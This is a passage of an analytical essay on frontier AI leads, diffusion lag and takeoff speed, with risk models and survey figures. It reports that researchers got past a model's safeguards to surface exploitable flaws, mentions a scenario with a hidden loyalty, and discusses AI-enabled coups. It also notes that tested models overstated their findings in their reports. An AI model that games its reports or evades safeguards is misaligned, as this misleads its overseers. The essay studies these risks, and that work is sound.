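An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This is an argument for more preparation time. The immediate cause of the lockdown was a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them.

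According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, also found the flaws in Amazon's report. If so, attackers could already do what the report described, and the order mainly delayed defenders. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing this, and the comparison covers only those flaws. Another way around the safeguards might have unlocked more dangerous skills.

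On 26 June the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Fortune, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The order had lasted 18 days, which gave Anthropic time to improve its filter but was far too short for a country to secure its computers.

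It also showed how much power over access a government can claim without a new law. According to Mayer Brown (2026), one of the letter's two legal grounds was a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The order, however, covered citizens of every foreign country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, since the user never receives the model's weights or code. The government didn't publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later.

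In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of Congress asked what criteria the department had used and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability. In July, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A department that can cut off a model this way could use the power to protect the public, but also to punish a company or keep the best AI for the government.

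Foreign governments and companies may respond by relying on models they can run themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the French developer Mistral presents its open-weight models as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI. An order meant to lengthen the lag could therefore have the opposite effect by leading other countries to fund open models.

### Giving different groups different lags

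Most proposals for escaping the trade-off let some groups have a capability well before others.

| Proposal | Who gets access early | What it assumes about lag |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | A small group, then larger ones | No rival releases an equivalent model between stages |
| Trusted access | Selected defenders | Defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute |
| Shared oversight | Auditors, lawmakers and other independent bodies | Overseers get the capability almost at once, while the public waits |
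| Delayed open weights | Everyone, after a set period | Other developers don't publish an equivalent sooner |

A developer can release capabilities in stages. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview in April to the safeguarded Fable 5 in June, then introduced three tiers of access for security professionals in October. A developer can learn from each stage and, as long as it keeps the weights, reverse it if something goes wrong. But the stages have to be completed before open models catch up. Open models are four to seven months behind in hacking, so attackers will have an equivalent model well before the end of a two-year sequence.

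**Trusted access.** Commey gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders are ready before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy their protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the head start in years.

| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average wait | Success with a 6-month head start | Success with an unlimited head start |
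|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 60% | 72% |
| 4.8 months | 6 months | 50% | 56% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 10% | 11% |

The middle row is closest to the hacking lag in 2026. In that case, extending the head start beyond six months adds little, because attackers will often have found a substitute by then. Helping defenders install repairs faster would do more. If installation took half as long, a six-month head start would succeed about 69% of the time.

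Someone also has to choose the defenders. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Whoever approves the list gains power over everyone who wants to be on it, so published criteria and a right of appeal would make this approach safer.

**Shared oversight.** A few dozen inspectors could check a leader without giving the public a dangerous capability. They could use the model through the developer's own service, without receiving the weights. Their tools would need to be nearly as capable as the leader's, since weaker ones might miss a hidden loyalty like the one in the Reeves scenario.

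After the June order, Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. This access could let the government restrain a reckless company, but it also strengthens the executive branch, and Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Giving the legislature and independent auditors access as well would help check both the company and the executive branch.

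Releasing a model's weights after a fixed delay limits how long insiders have a capability to themselves and gives the developer time for tests. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, for instance, it tested versions it had deliberately retrained to be dangerous. But one developer can't prolong the delay by itself. If a rival publishes an equivalent model after six months, a developer that waits 12 months doesn't postpone public access beyond six, while one that waits only three brings it forward to three.

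A developer can't recall published weights, so waiting to publish them is safer if the people in control will still give up their advantage later. Davidson and colleagues warn that these people might not, because coup leaders could use AI to stay in power indefinitely.

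## Whether automated AI research could reopen a large lead

Staged releases and delayed open weights depend on knowing roughly how soon rivals will catch up, which took several months in 2026. That could change if AI systems take over designing and training better ones. A better model speeds up research, the research produces a still better model, and the company with the best model gets this help first.

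Suppose a leader is six months ahead when its models double the pace of its research. The table shows where the two companies stand a year later, depending on when the rival's research speeds up too.

| When the rival speeds up | Capability gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Leader's margin in months |
|---|---|---|
| Not within the year | 18 | 9 |
| Six months after the leader | 12 | 6 |
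| At the same time as the leader | 6 | 3 |

In the middle row, the rival follows the same path six months later, so its lag in time stays the same but the capability gap doubles. In the bottom row, the time lag halves because the rival covers the original capability gap in half the time.

The leader's margin therefore depends on how soon rivals get equally good research tools, and secrecy delays those rivals. Anthropic reviewed a draft of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by the outside evaluation group METR, and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It did so to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

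Using a model internally before releasing it also helps the leader. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for three and a half months before the public got a similar model. If it had doubled the pace of their research throughout, Anthropic would have gained three and a half months of progress at the old pace.

Releasing the model gives away some of this advantage, because rivals can then use it for their own research or distil it. The leader loses more of the advantage when staff leave. It may also run out of easy improvements first, or may wait before using a new model for research, as Anthropic does.

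### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines when a temporary lead starts to feed itself. The model has two blocs, which could be countries or alliances, and assumes that AI can do any job a person can. It follows three gaps between the leader and the follower:

- x is the gap in the quality of their technology.
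- z is the gap in how widely they deploy AI.
- h is the gap in hardware.

All three are natural logarithms of ratios. An x of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader's technology is twice as good, and 1.39 means it is four times as good. The gaps change over time as follows:

dx/dt = φ + λ_x·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λ_z·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λ_h·h

Here y is the income gap, which is also a logarithm and grows with the other gaps. The table defines the coefficients and lists the yearly values Sytsma tried.

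| Coefficient | What it describes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in quality, deployment and hardware, which later fades | 0 to 1 |
| λ_x | Whether the quality gap shrinks by itself (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ_z | How fast the deployment gap shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ_h | How fast the hardware gap shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
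| β | How much wider deployment improves quality | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better quality widens deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The parameter λ_x represents the effect of automated AI research. When λ_x is positive, better technology helps the leader improve its technology faster than the follower can copy it.

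If hardware is plentiful, the quality and deployment gaps close after the head start only if both of these conditions hold:

- λ_x + λ_z < 0
- λ_x × λ_z > β × ρ

The first condition fails if research progress speeds up further research strongly enough. The second can fail even when technology spreads to the follower, because the leader learns from wide deployment how to improve its systems, and better systems attract more users. In one of Sytsma's examples, λ_x and λ_z are both −0.15, β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4. The second condition fails because λ_xλ_z is 0.0225 and βρ is 0.08, so the lead grows.

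A hardware shortage changes the result because deployment can't grow faster than the hardware. The second condition becomes λ_x(λ_h + μ) > βμ. With λ_h at −0.15 and μ at 0.05, as in the same example, the left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.01, so the lead fades. If the leader put twice as much of its extra income into hardware, the two sides would be 0.0075 and 0.02, and the lead would grow again. A chip shortage can therefore hold a leader back or protect it, depending on how much of its extra income it puts into hardware.

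None of these conditions depends on the head start, so in this model a longer head start makes the gaps larger but can't turn a shrinking lead into a growing one. Ignoring feedback, at the average head start Sytsma tried, three months produce a quality gap of about 0.125 and 24 months produce a gap of 1. If the small gap then grows with a λ_x of 0.5 while the large one shrinks with a λ_x of −0.15, and nothing else affects them, the small gap overtakes the large one after a little more than three years.

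### How strong the feedback might be

Sytsma bases the upper limit for λ_x on Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*. Software progress has recently been equivalent to doubling the available computing power about every six months, a growth rate of ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 a year. Automated research might make it three to six times as fast, and Sytsma uses a factor of four. The calculation assumes that half of software progress counts towards the quality of a bloc's technology and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, while the rest spreads to the follower:

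0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53 a year

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5. The quarter is a guess, and the result is proportional to it. The table shows the result for different guesses, with everything else kept the same.

| Share of the speed-up that stays with the leader | Result per year | Time for x to double if the result is λ_x | Leader's gain in quality if the rival automates six months later |
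|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 | 40 months | 11% |
| 25% | 0.53 | 16 months | 30% |
| 50% | 1.05 | 8 months | 69% |
| 100% | 2.1 | 4 months | 186% |

Because x is a logarithm, doubling it squares the ratio. A leader whose technology is 1.5 times as good would be 2.25 times as good after one doubling and about five times as good after two.

Using this figure as λ_x is a problem because the calculation gives the speed at which the gap widens when only the leader has automated its research, while λ_x multiplies a gap that already exists. The two are equal only when x is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. With a fixed speed-up, x would grow by the same amount each year instead of growing faster as it gets larger.

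The table's last column assumes that the speed-up is fixed and ends when the rival automates too. On Sytsma's own assumptions, a leader with six months to itself improves its relative position by 30%, which is useful but far from permanent dominance. A leader that kept all of the speed-up would nearly triple its advantage in the same six months, so keeping methods secret could matter as much as automating first.

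### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with coefficients drawn at random from their ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before it began to fade. This is how long the leader kept its outside advantages, which isn't quite the same as a margin of 3 to 24 months. Investment responded quickly to differences in productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

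| Head start | Lead fades, fast investment | Lead fades, slow investment | Hundredfold income gap, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs, regardless of how long the head start lasted, because the stability conditions in the equations don't include the head start. In the other runs the lead grew but didn't reach a hundredfold income gap, and by year 20 the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

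Feedback affected the chance of a hundredfold gap much more than the head start did. Lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised that chance from about 42% to 60%, averaged over fast and slow investment. Roughly 78% of runs with a positive feedback parameter, λ_x, ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. These two shares are estimates based on how Sytsma drew λ_x. The draws were spread evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive value, as did 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap.

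The same range makes dominance look likely because it assumes a 62.5% chance that research is self-reinforcing. A hundredfold gap emerged in 78% of the self-reinforcing runs and 5% of the others, or 51% of all runs. If only a quarter of the runs had been self-reinforcing and those two rates had stayed the same, the overall share would have been about 24%. The simulations are therefore better evidence of which assumptions matter than of how likely dominance is.

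Even with self-reinforcing research, a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to open. In 80 runs without it, the leader reached that gap later by spending its extra income on hardware, and in two it did so through the feedback loop between deployment and quality.

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower tries to stop the leader once the leader's income is five times the follower's. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's computing power, supply chains and research. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each strategy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

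| Policy | Strength | Research feeds itself | Research doesn't feed itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works better when it starts earlier, and strong denial that begins soon enough prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in the self-reinforcing runs. Denial has a weak effect in these runs partly because Sytsma assumed that medium denial lowers λ_x by only 0.04, while positive values of λ_x average about 0.25. A policy that stopped the leader from running its automated researchers would change λ_x far more.

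Sytsma's model assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want, and it leaves out misuse, so its results bear only on the danger of concentrated power. A leader that pulls ahead by handing its research to AI may also be losing the ability to check that research. A hundredfold income doesn't automatically bring military or political control, and Sytsma leaves open whether it would.

### The case for a software intelligence explosion

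Eth and Davidson argue that AI systems able to do all AI research could start a runaway feedback loop even without more chips. Better algorithms would make the AI researchers more capable or able to run on less compute, and they would then find further improvements faster. Ideas get harder to find, but Eth and Davidson think the historical evidence on how research effort improves algorithms suggests that the feedback could outweigh these diminishing returns.

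Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, build a model around this comparison. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that research effort per month rises in proportion to software efficiency. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones go as follows:

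| Returns, r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The size of the explosion also depends on how much automation speeds up research at the start and how close software already is to its physical limits.

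The effect on a lead could be large. Suppose r is 2 and a rival follows exactly the same path six months later. When the leader completes its first doubling of software efficiency, its software is twice as efficient as the rival's. When it completes its seventh, in month 19, its software is about 19 times as efficient, though the rival is still six months behind. If r is 0.5, the leader's advantage shrinks instead, because the leader slows down first.

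Automated AI research is the strongest reason to think a lead of a few months could become decisive. It also makes the outcome hard to predict, because a modest error in estimating r can change whether we expect progress to speed up at all. The argument also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader in the meantime.

### How experiments limit the loop

AI researchers may have plenty of ideas and too few chips to test them. Training a frontier model takes months, and many improvements show up only in expensive experiments. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. A method that halves the computing needed for a run also halves its length on the same chips. But developers could use the saved computing to train a larger model, and the run would then take as long as before.

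Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through how much this bottleneck might cost. Overall progress comes from software improvements and from growth in the computing power used for training. If each normally contributes half, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and experimental computing power are about equally important to software progress:

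speed-up in software = √(speed-up in labour)

A threefold speed-up in software therefore needs a ninefold speed-up in labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the shares, Cotra gets a range of four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required labour speed-up keeps rising, and Cotra's rough guess is ten for a company that has already been accelerating for months. By the same formula, a hundredfold speed-up in labour would make software progress ten times as fast. If more thinking can't replace experiments at all, the available chips would limit the speed-up.

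This bottleneck slows the leader but may still widen the leader's margin. Suppose a rival has equally good models and researchers but only a tenth of the computing power. While people do the research, the rival improves its software at about 32% of the leader's pace under Cotra's formula, since √0.1 is about 0.32. Once AI does the research, chips supply the labour as well as run the experiments. The rival can run only a tenth as many AI researchers and a tenth as many experiments, so it improves its software at 10% of the leader's pace.

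That is a rough upper estimate. Thousands of AI researchers working in parallel may duplicate one another's work, so having ten times as many would help less. A rival can also copy results it couldn't have discovered itself. Still, chip controls would hold back Chinese developers more after research is automated than they do now, and companies with similar numbers of chips would stay closer together in capability.

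### How far AI already speeds up research

METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main statistical estimate, based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

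Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

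Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold to produce this result. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. The similarity is limited evidence that either figure is right, because Cotra's is very uncertain and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

The blogger nostalgebraist gives a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. Anthropic had no similar jump until late 2025, and may have just gotten the same benefit later. If so, its pace doubled because it adopted a method its rival already had, not because a leader was using its AI to extend its lead. METR thinks other causes mattered in late 2025, but it attributes most of the current speed-up to AI.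 Since Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, outsiders can't tell who is right.

Tests of the models show a similar split between fast progress on well-defined work and weakness elsewhere. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

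Judgement has improved less. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of whether AI can choose what to investigate, which is a large part of research. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which teaches a model to learn from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the human method. Sol achieved 15% of its gain and Fable achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and both overstated their findings in their reports. Two newer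 models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

This is a test against a single method, and a human researcher asked to match a particular published success might also fail. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

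The findings can all be true because METR studied a company in which people choose the questions and AI does much of the work, while Epoch AI tested what AI can do when it also has to find the idea. A company can double its pace without fully automating research. But if people still supply the best ideas, their judgement limits the feedback loop, and the scenario Eth and Davidson describe hasn't started yet.

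### Signs that leads had begun to grow

Faster progress by one company wouldn't be enough to show that its lead was growing. In the example at the start of this section, the leader doubles its pace in every row, but its margin after a year can be three, six or nine months. The lag in clock time shows whether a rival is keeping up, and it should be measured over several of the rival's releases, preferably on private tests. A lag that rose from six months to nine and then twelve as the rival released new models would be good evidence of a growing lead.

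There was no clear sign in 2026 that automated AI research was reopening a large lead. The leading American companies kept overtaking one another, and the best Chinese models stayed within months of the frontier. A company that stayed ahead through two or three of its rivals' major releases would break that pattern.

If AI research is speeding itself up, the pace of progress should keep rising. If Anthropic's progress settles at twice the old rate, nostalgebraist's explanation will look more plausible. If it rises to three and then four times the old rate with successive models, while staff and computing power grow as before, feedback becomes the more likely cause. Success on tests like Epoch AI's would strengthen that conclusion, since AI would then be supplying ideas as well as labour.

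Comparing companies requires taking the same measurements at each. If METR found that all the leading developers had doubled their pace at about the same time, their margins in months would probably be shrinking. If it found a speed-up at only one, that company's margin would be growing. METR could publish the dates and scores of internal models without revealing how a company trained them, which would protect trade secrets better than publishing its full evidence.

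Those dates matter because a lead may grow inside a company long before the public can see it. A developer whose best model is worth more as a researcher than as a product has a reason not to release it, and progress would then seem to slow down in public while it sped up inside the company. Longer delays between a model's first internal use and its release would therefore also be a warning sign, unless the developer could show that it was using the time for safety testing.

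## Whether margin and lag predict risk shares better than speed

If automated research puts one company far ahead, concentrated power becomes a larger share of the total risk. If it speeds up every company equally, the risks may all grow together. A government dividing its attention between misalignment, misuse, accidents and structural risk would need different plans for these two cases, even if takeoff lasted equally long in both.

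The claim about margin and lag concerns shares, and a faster takeoff that doubled every risk would leave all the shares unchanged.

### How each variable acts on each source

If racing leads a developer to release a misaligned system and disaster follows, the table below lists the disaster under misalignment and treats racing as something that made it more likely. The table also splits structural risk into conflict between rivals and concentrated power, because a wider margin usually raises one and lowers the other.

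| Source | Leader's margin | Diffusion lag | Takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Direct: a wider margin leaves time for safety work | Through the margin: fast copying brings rivals closer | Direct: a faster takeoff leaves less time to find and fix flaws |
| Misuse | Through the lag: close rivals may publish weights or weaken safeguards | Direct: a shorter lag gives attackers the capability sooner | Direct: a faster takeoff brings more new dangers each month |
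| Accident | Direct: a wider margin allows more testing | Direct, both ways: a short lag adds careless operators, a long one leaves everyone with the same few suppliers | Direct: a faster takeoff leaves less time to learn from small failures |
| Conflict between rivals | Direct: a wider margin usually reduces racing, but a desperate laggard may attack | Through the margin | Direct: a faster takeoff leaves less time to negotiate |
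| Concentrated power | Direct: a wider margin increases it | Direct: a longer lag increases it | Mostly through the margin: each month of lead is worth more |

Misuse depends most clearly on lag, though the effect may differ by field. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the transition to advanced AI could go wrong, predicts that AI will help defenders more than attackers in hacking. Even a small charity could afford AI agents that install updates and watch for intruders around the clock. The author is less sure about biological weapons. If that's right, a short lag will become less dangerous in hacking over time, but defenders against biological weapons will still need a long one.

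Speed can also concentrate power without any change in the leader's margin. According to the same essay, legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch. In a fast takeoff, a president might use AI against political opponents before judges or lawmakers could respond, even if several companies had equally good models.

It's less clear how much the spread of capabilities matters for misalignment. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that people could permanently lose power to one misaligned system or to many, so knowing which takeoffs produce a single winner doesn't settle how large the risk is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the number of systems does matter. They suggest that humans might gain influence among several superintelligences by joining coalitions, as small countries often do.

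### A calculation with assumed numbers

To compare the three variables, we need a starting weight for each source of risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about the chance of catastrophes by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts' average estimates were 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for centralised power, and about 17% each for misalignment and competitive dynamics.

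These figures are close enough to justify equal weights of 30 for misalignment, misuse and structural risk, with structural risk divided equally between conflict and concentrated power. The weight of 10 for accidents and all the multipliers below are guesses. At the start, the leader's margin is 3 months, the lag is 6 months and takeoff lasts 24 months.

| Source | Starting weight | Margin doubles to 6 months | Lag halves to 3 months | Takeoff halves to 12 months |
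|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 30 | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 1.6 |
| Misuse | 30 | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |
| Accident | 10 | × 0.8 | × 1.2 | × 1.4 |
| Conflict | 15 | × 0.8 | × 1 | × 1.4 |
| Concentrated power | 15 | × 2 | × 0.6 | × 2 |

Halving the takeoff has the same effect on concentrated power as doubling the margin, because either change doubles the margin relative to the length of takeoff. Each column changes one variable and keeps the other two fixed. The resulting shares are:

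| | Start | Margin doubles | Lag halves | Takeoff halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 30% | 21% | 24% | 31% |
| Misuse | 30% | 30% | 48% | 27% |
| Accident | 10% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| Conflict | 15% | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| Concentrated power | 15% | 30% | 7% | 19% |
| Total weight | 100 | 101 | 126 | 155 |
| Percentage points that change source | – | 15 | 18 | 5 |

The bottom row adds up the shares gained by the sources that grew. Speed changes the total risk most, raising it by 55%, but changes the shares least, because it makes every source worse by a fairly similar factor. Doubling the margin hardly changes the total but doubles the share from concentrated power. On these assumptions, margin and lag predict the shares better than speed does, although speed is the better predictor of total risk.

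The experts' estimates show that the total can change a lot while the shares change little. Saeri and colleagues also asked them about a future in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. The estimates fell to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, 11% for centralised power, 9% for misalignment and 7% for competitive dynamics. The sum of the four fell by nearly half, but only about 5 percentage points of share moved between categories. The categories overlap, so the sum isn't a probability, and taking precautions isn't the same as having a slower takeoff.

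### When speed comes out ahead

The result depends heavily on the assumption that halving the takeoff time multiplies misalignment risk by only 1.6. If engineers need 18 months to find and fix a serious flaw, cutting the takeoff from 24 months to 12 would leave them too little time, and misalignment risk might rise fourfold instead. Misalignment would then make up 53% of the total risk, and 23 percentage points would shift between sources, more than for margin or lag. With the other numbers unchanged, speed shifts the shares more than either margin or lag does once the misalignment multiplier is above about 3.2.

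A faster takeoff leaves less time to correct misalignment whatever the leader's margin is, which is a serious objection to the claim that margin and lag predict risk shares better than speed. The leader can make up for some of the lost time by pausing. But if correcting misalignment takes 18 months, a 12-month takeoff and a 3-month margin leave too little time, because the leader has at most 15 months before it loses first place. A 6-month margin would give it the full 18, but only if it used the whole margin for safety. If takeoff lasted a few weeks, no margin seen in 2026 would be enough.

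The comparison also treats halving the takeoff time as equivalent to halving the lag, although people disagree much more about takeoff. Shortening takeoff from 24 months to 3 is three halvings. If the original multipliers applied to each, 17 percentage points would shift from one source of risk to another, and the total weight would almost quadruple. Someone who thinks the lag could be either 3 or 6 months, and takeoff either 3 or 24, would therefore learn about as much about the shares from finding out the lag as from finding out the takeoff time.

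### Whether margin and lag are separate from speed

Margin and lag partly result from speed. As *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains, a lead in clock time shrinks when progress accelerates and most ideas are public. Some of the effect attributed to margin in the calculation might therefore be due to speed.

If halving the length of the takeoff also halved the margin and the lag, 13 percentage points of the risk would change source in the calculation, instead of 5. Speed would then be a much better predictor than it first seemed, though still slightly worse than the margin alone. Causation can also run the other way, since competition may make takeoff faster, as in Gan's model.

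Speed also affects whether a margin matters. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the second system is months behind but attacks and defences take days, and the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. Under those conditions, a lead that seems small between software companies could be decisive. The length of the margin relative to takeoff therefore predicts concentrated power better than the margin or takeoff speed alone.

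Margin and lag still have some use despite this objection. Two takeoffs can last equally long but differ in how many developers take part and who can download their models, and speed can't explain any difference in risk shares between those takeoffs.

### If alignment is very hard or very easy

The difficulty of alignment could matter more than all three variables. Doubling the starting weight for misalignment would raise its share from 30% to 46%, and real disagreements are much larger than a factor of two. Gan cites estimates of AI catastrophe as low as 5% to 10% (medians among AI researchers) and as high as 75% (for a takeoff at full speed). These estimates don't all cover the same events or periods, but that alone doesn't explain such a wide range.

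The 2026 essay describes one way that small differences could lead to very different outcomes. If each generation of AI helps to align the next, misalignment will probably either grow or shrink over time. For example, after ten generations, misalignment that grew by 20% per generation would be about six times as bad, while only about a tenth would remain if it shrank by 20% per generation. A few extra months of lead might help engineers make misalignment shrink instead of grow, but they wouldn't help much if nobody knew how.

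Competition also distorts safety decisions more in Gan's model when difficulty, and therefore the initial danger, is higher. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, a lab in a race accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts the danger by at least 8.3% a month. That is 33 times the reduction that would justify a delay under a rule for all labs. If the chance is 25%, the lab requires 1.7%, which is 6.9 times the reduction needed under such a rule.

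Margin and lag could still explain most of the remaining variation in risk shares if we knew how hard alignment was. We don't, so a forecast based only on margin and lag could be badly wrong. Governments can influence both by merging projects or restricting access, but they can't make alignment easy by law. Margin and lag are therefore useful for policy, but that doesn't make them the best predictors.

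### Whether today's lag would last

The 2026 lag of four to nine months could grow or shrink quickly during takeoff, and it describes only general capability. A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's correction distinguished a "broad" advantage, across many capabilities, from a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in one important capability. A rival might be six months behind overall but years behind in the one skill that decides a conflict.

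The claim therefore depends on the lag during takeoff, which nobody has measured. Nobody has measured takeoff speed either, but researchers can at least track margin and lag now and watch for changes. A current figure is a reasonable starting point for a forecast if the forecaster also says what would change it.

### Catastrophes with several causes

The 2026 essay's guess is that if advanced AI turns out badly, the most likely form is a "hot mess", in which many problems add up and no single event or cause is to blame. If so, dividing the risk into exclusive shares will be partly arbitrary. Suppose criminals misuse a model that a company rushed to release, and a government uses the attacks as an excuse to seize power. Misuse, racing and concentrated power would all have contributed, and removing any one might have prevented the outcome.

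Analysts could instead estimate how much the total risk would fall if they removed each source separately. Unlike risk shares, these reductions could add up to more than 100% of the total risk, because one disaster may depend on several causes. Margin and lag might still predict which reduction is largest.

### One history without a catastrophe

The years from 2024 to 2026 can't show how risk shares vary. The leading American companies stayed within about three months of one another, and there was no comparable world with a two-year margin. AI also caused no catastrophes that could be sorted by source.

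Even the total risk remains uncertain. If the chance of catastrophe had been 1% a year, the probability of going three years without one would have been 97%. At 10% a year, it would still have been 73%. Three years without a catastrophe are only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower figure, so they hardly help us choose between the two.

Researchers could learn more from smaller incidents. The lag differs between hacking, biology and other skills, so they could check whether misuse rises soonest in fields where open models catch up fastest. They would have to allow for how easy each field is to defend and how many people want to attack it. This comparison would test the claim about misuse fairly well, but not the claim about concentrated power, because no company has had a very large lead.

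### What surveys and scenarios record

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) reports specialists' opinions on both speed and concentration. The specialists rated 47 possible conditions, such as a fast takeoff or an arms race, for likelihood and for impact on stability and security. A higher impact score means more danger.

| Subject | Least dangerous condition | Most dangerous condition | Difference |
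|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Slow, 0.20 | Fast, 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Distribution | Available to everyone, 0.40 | Concentrated in one group, 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Competition | Cooperation, 0.13 | Arms race, 0.86 | 0.73 |

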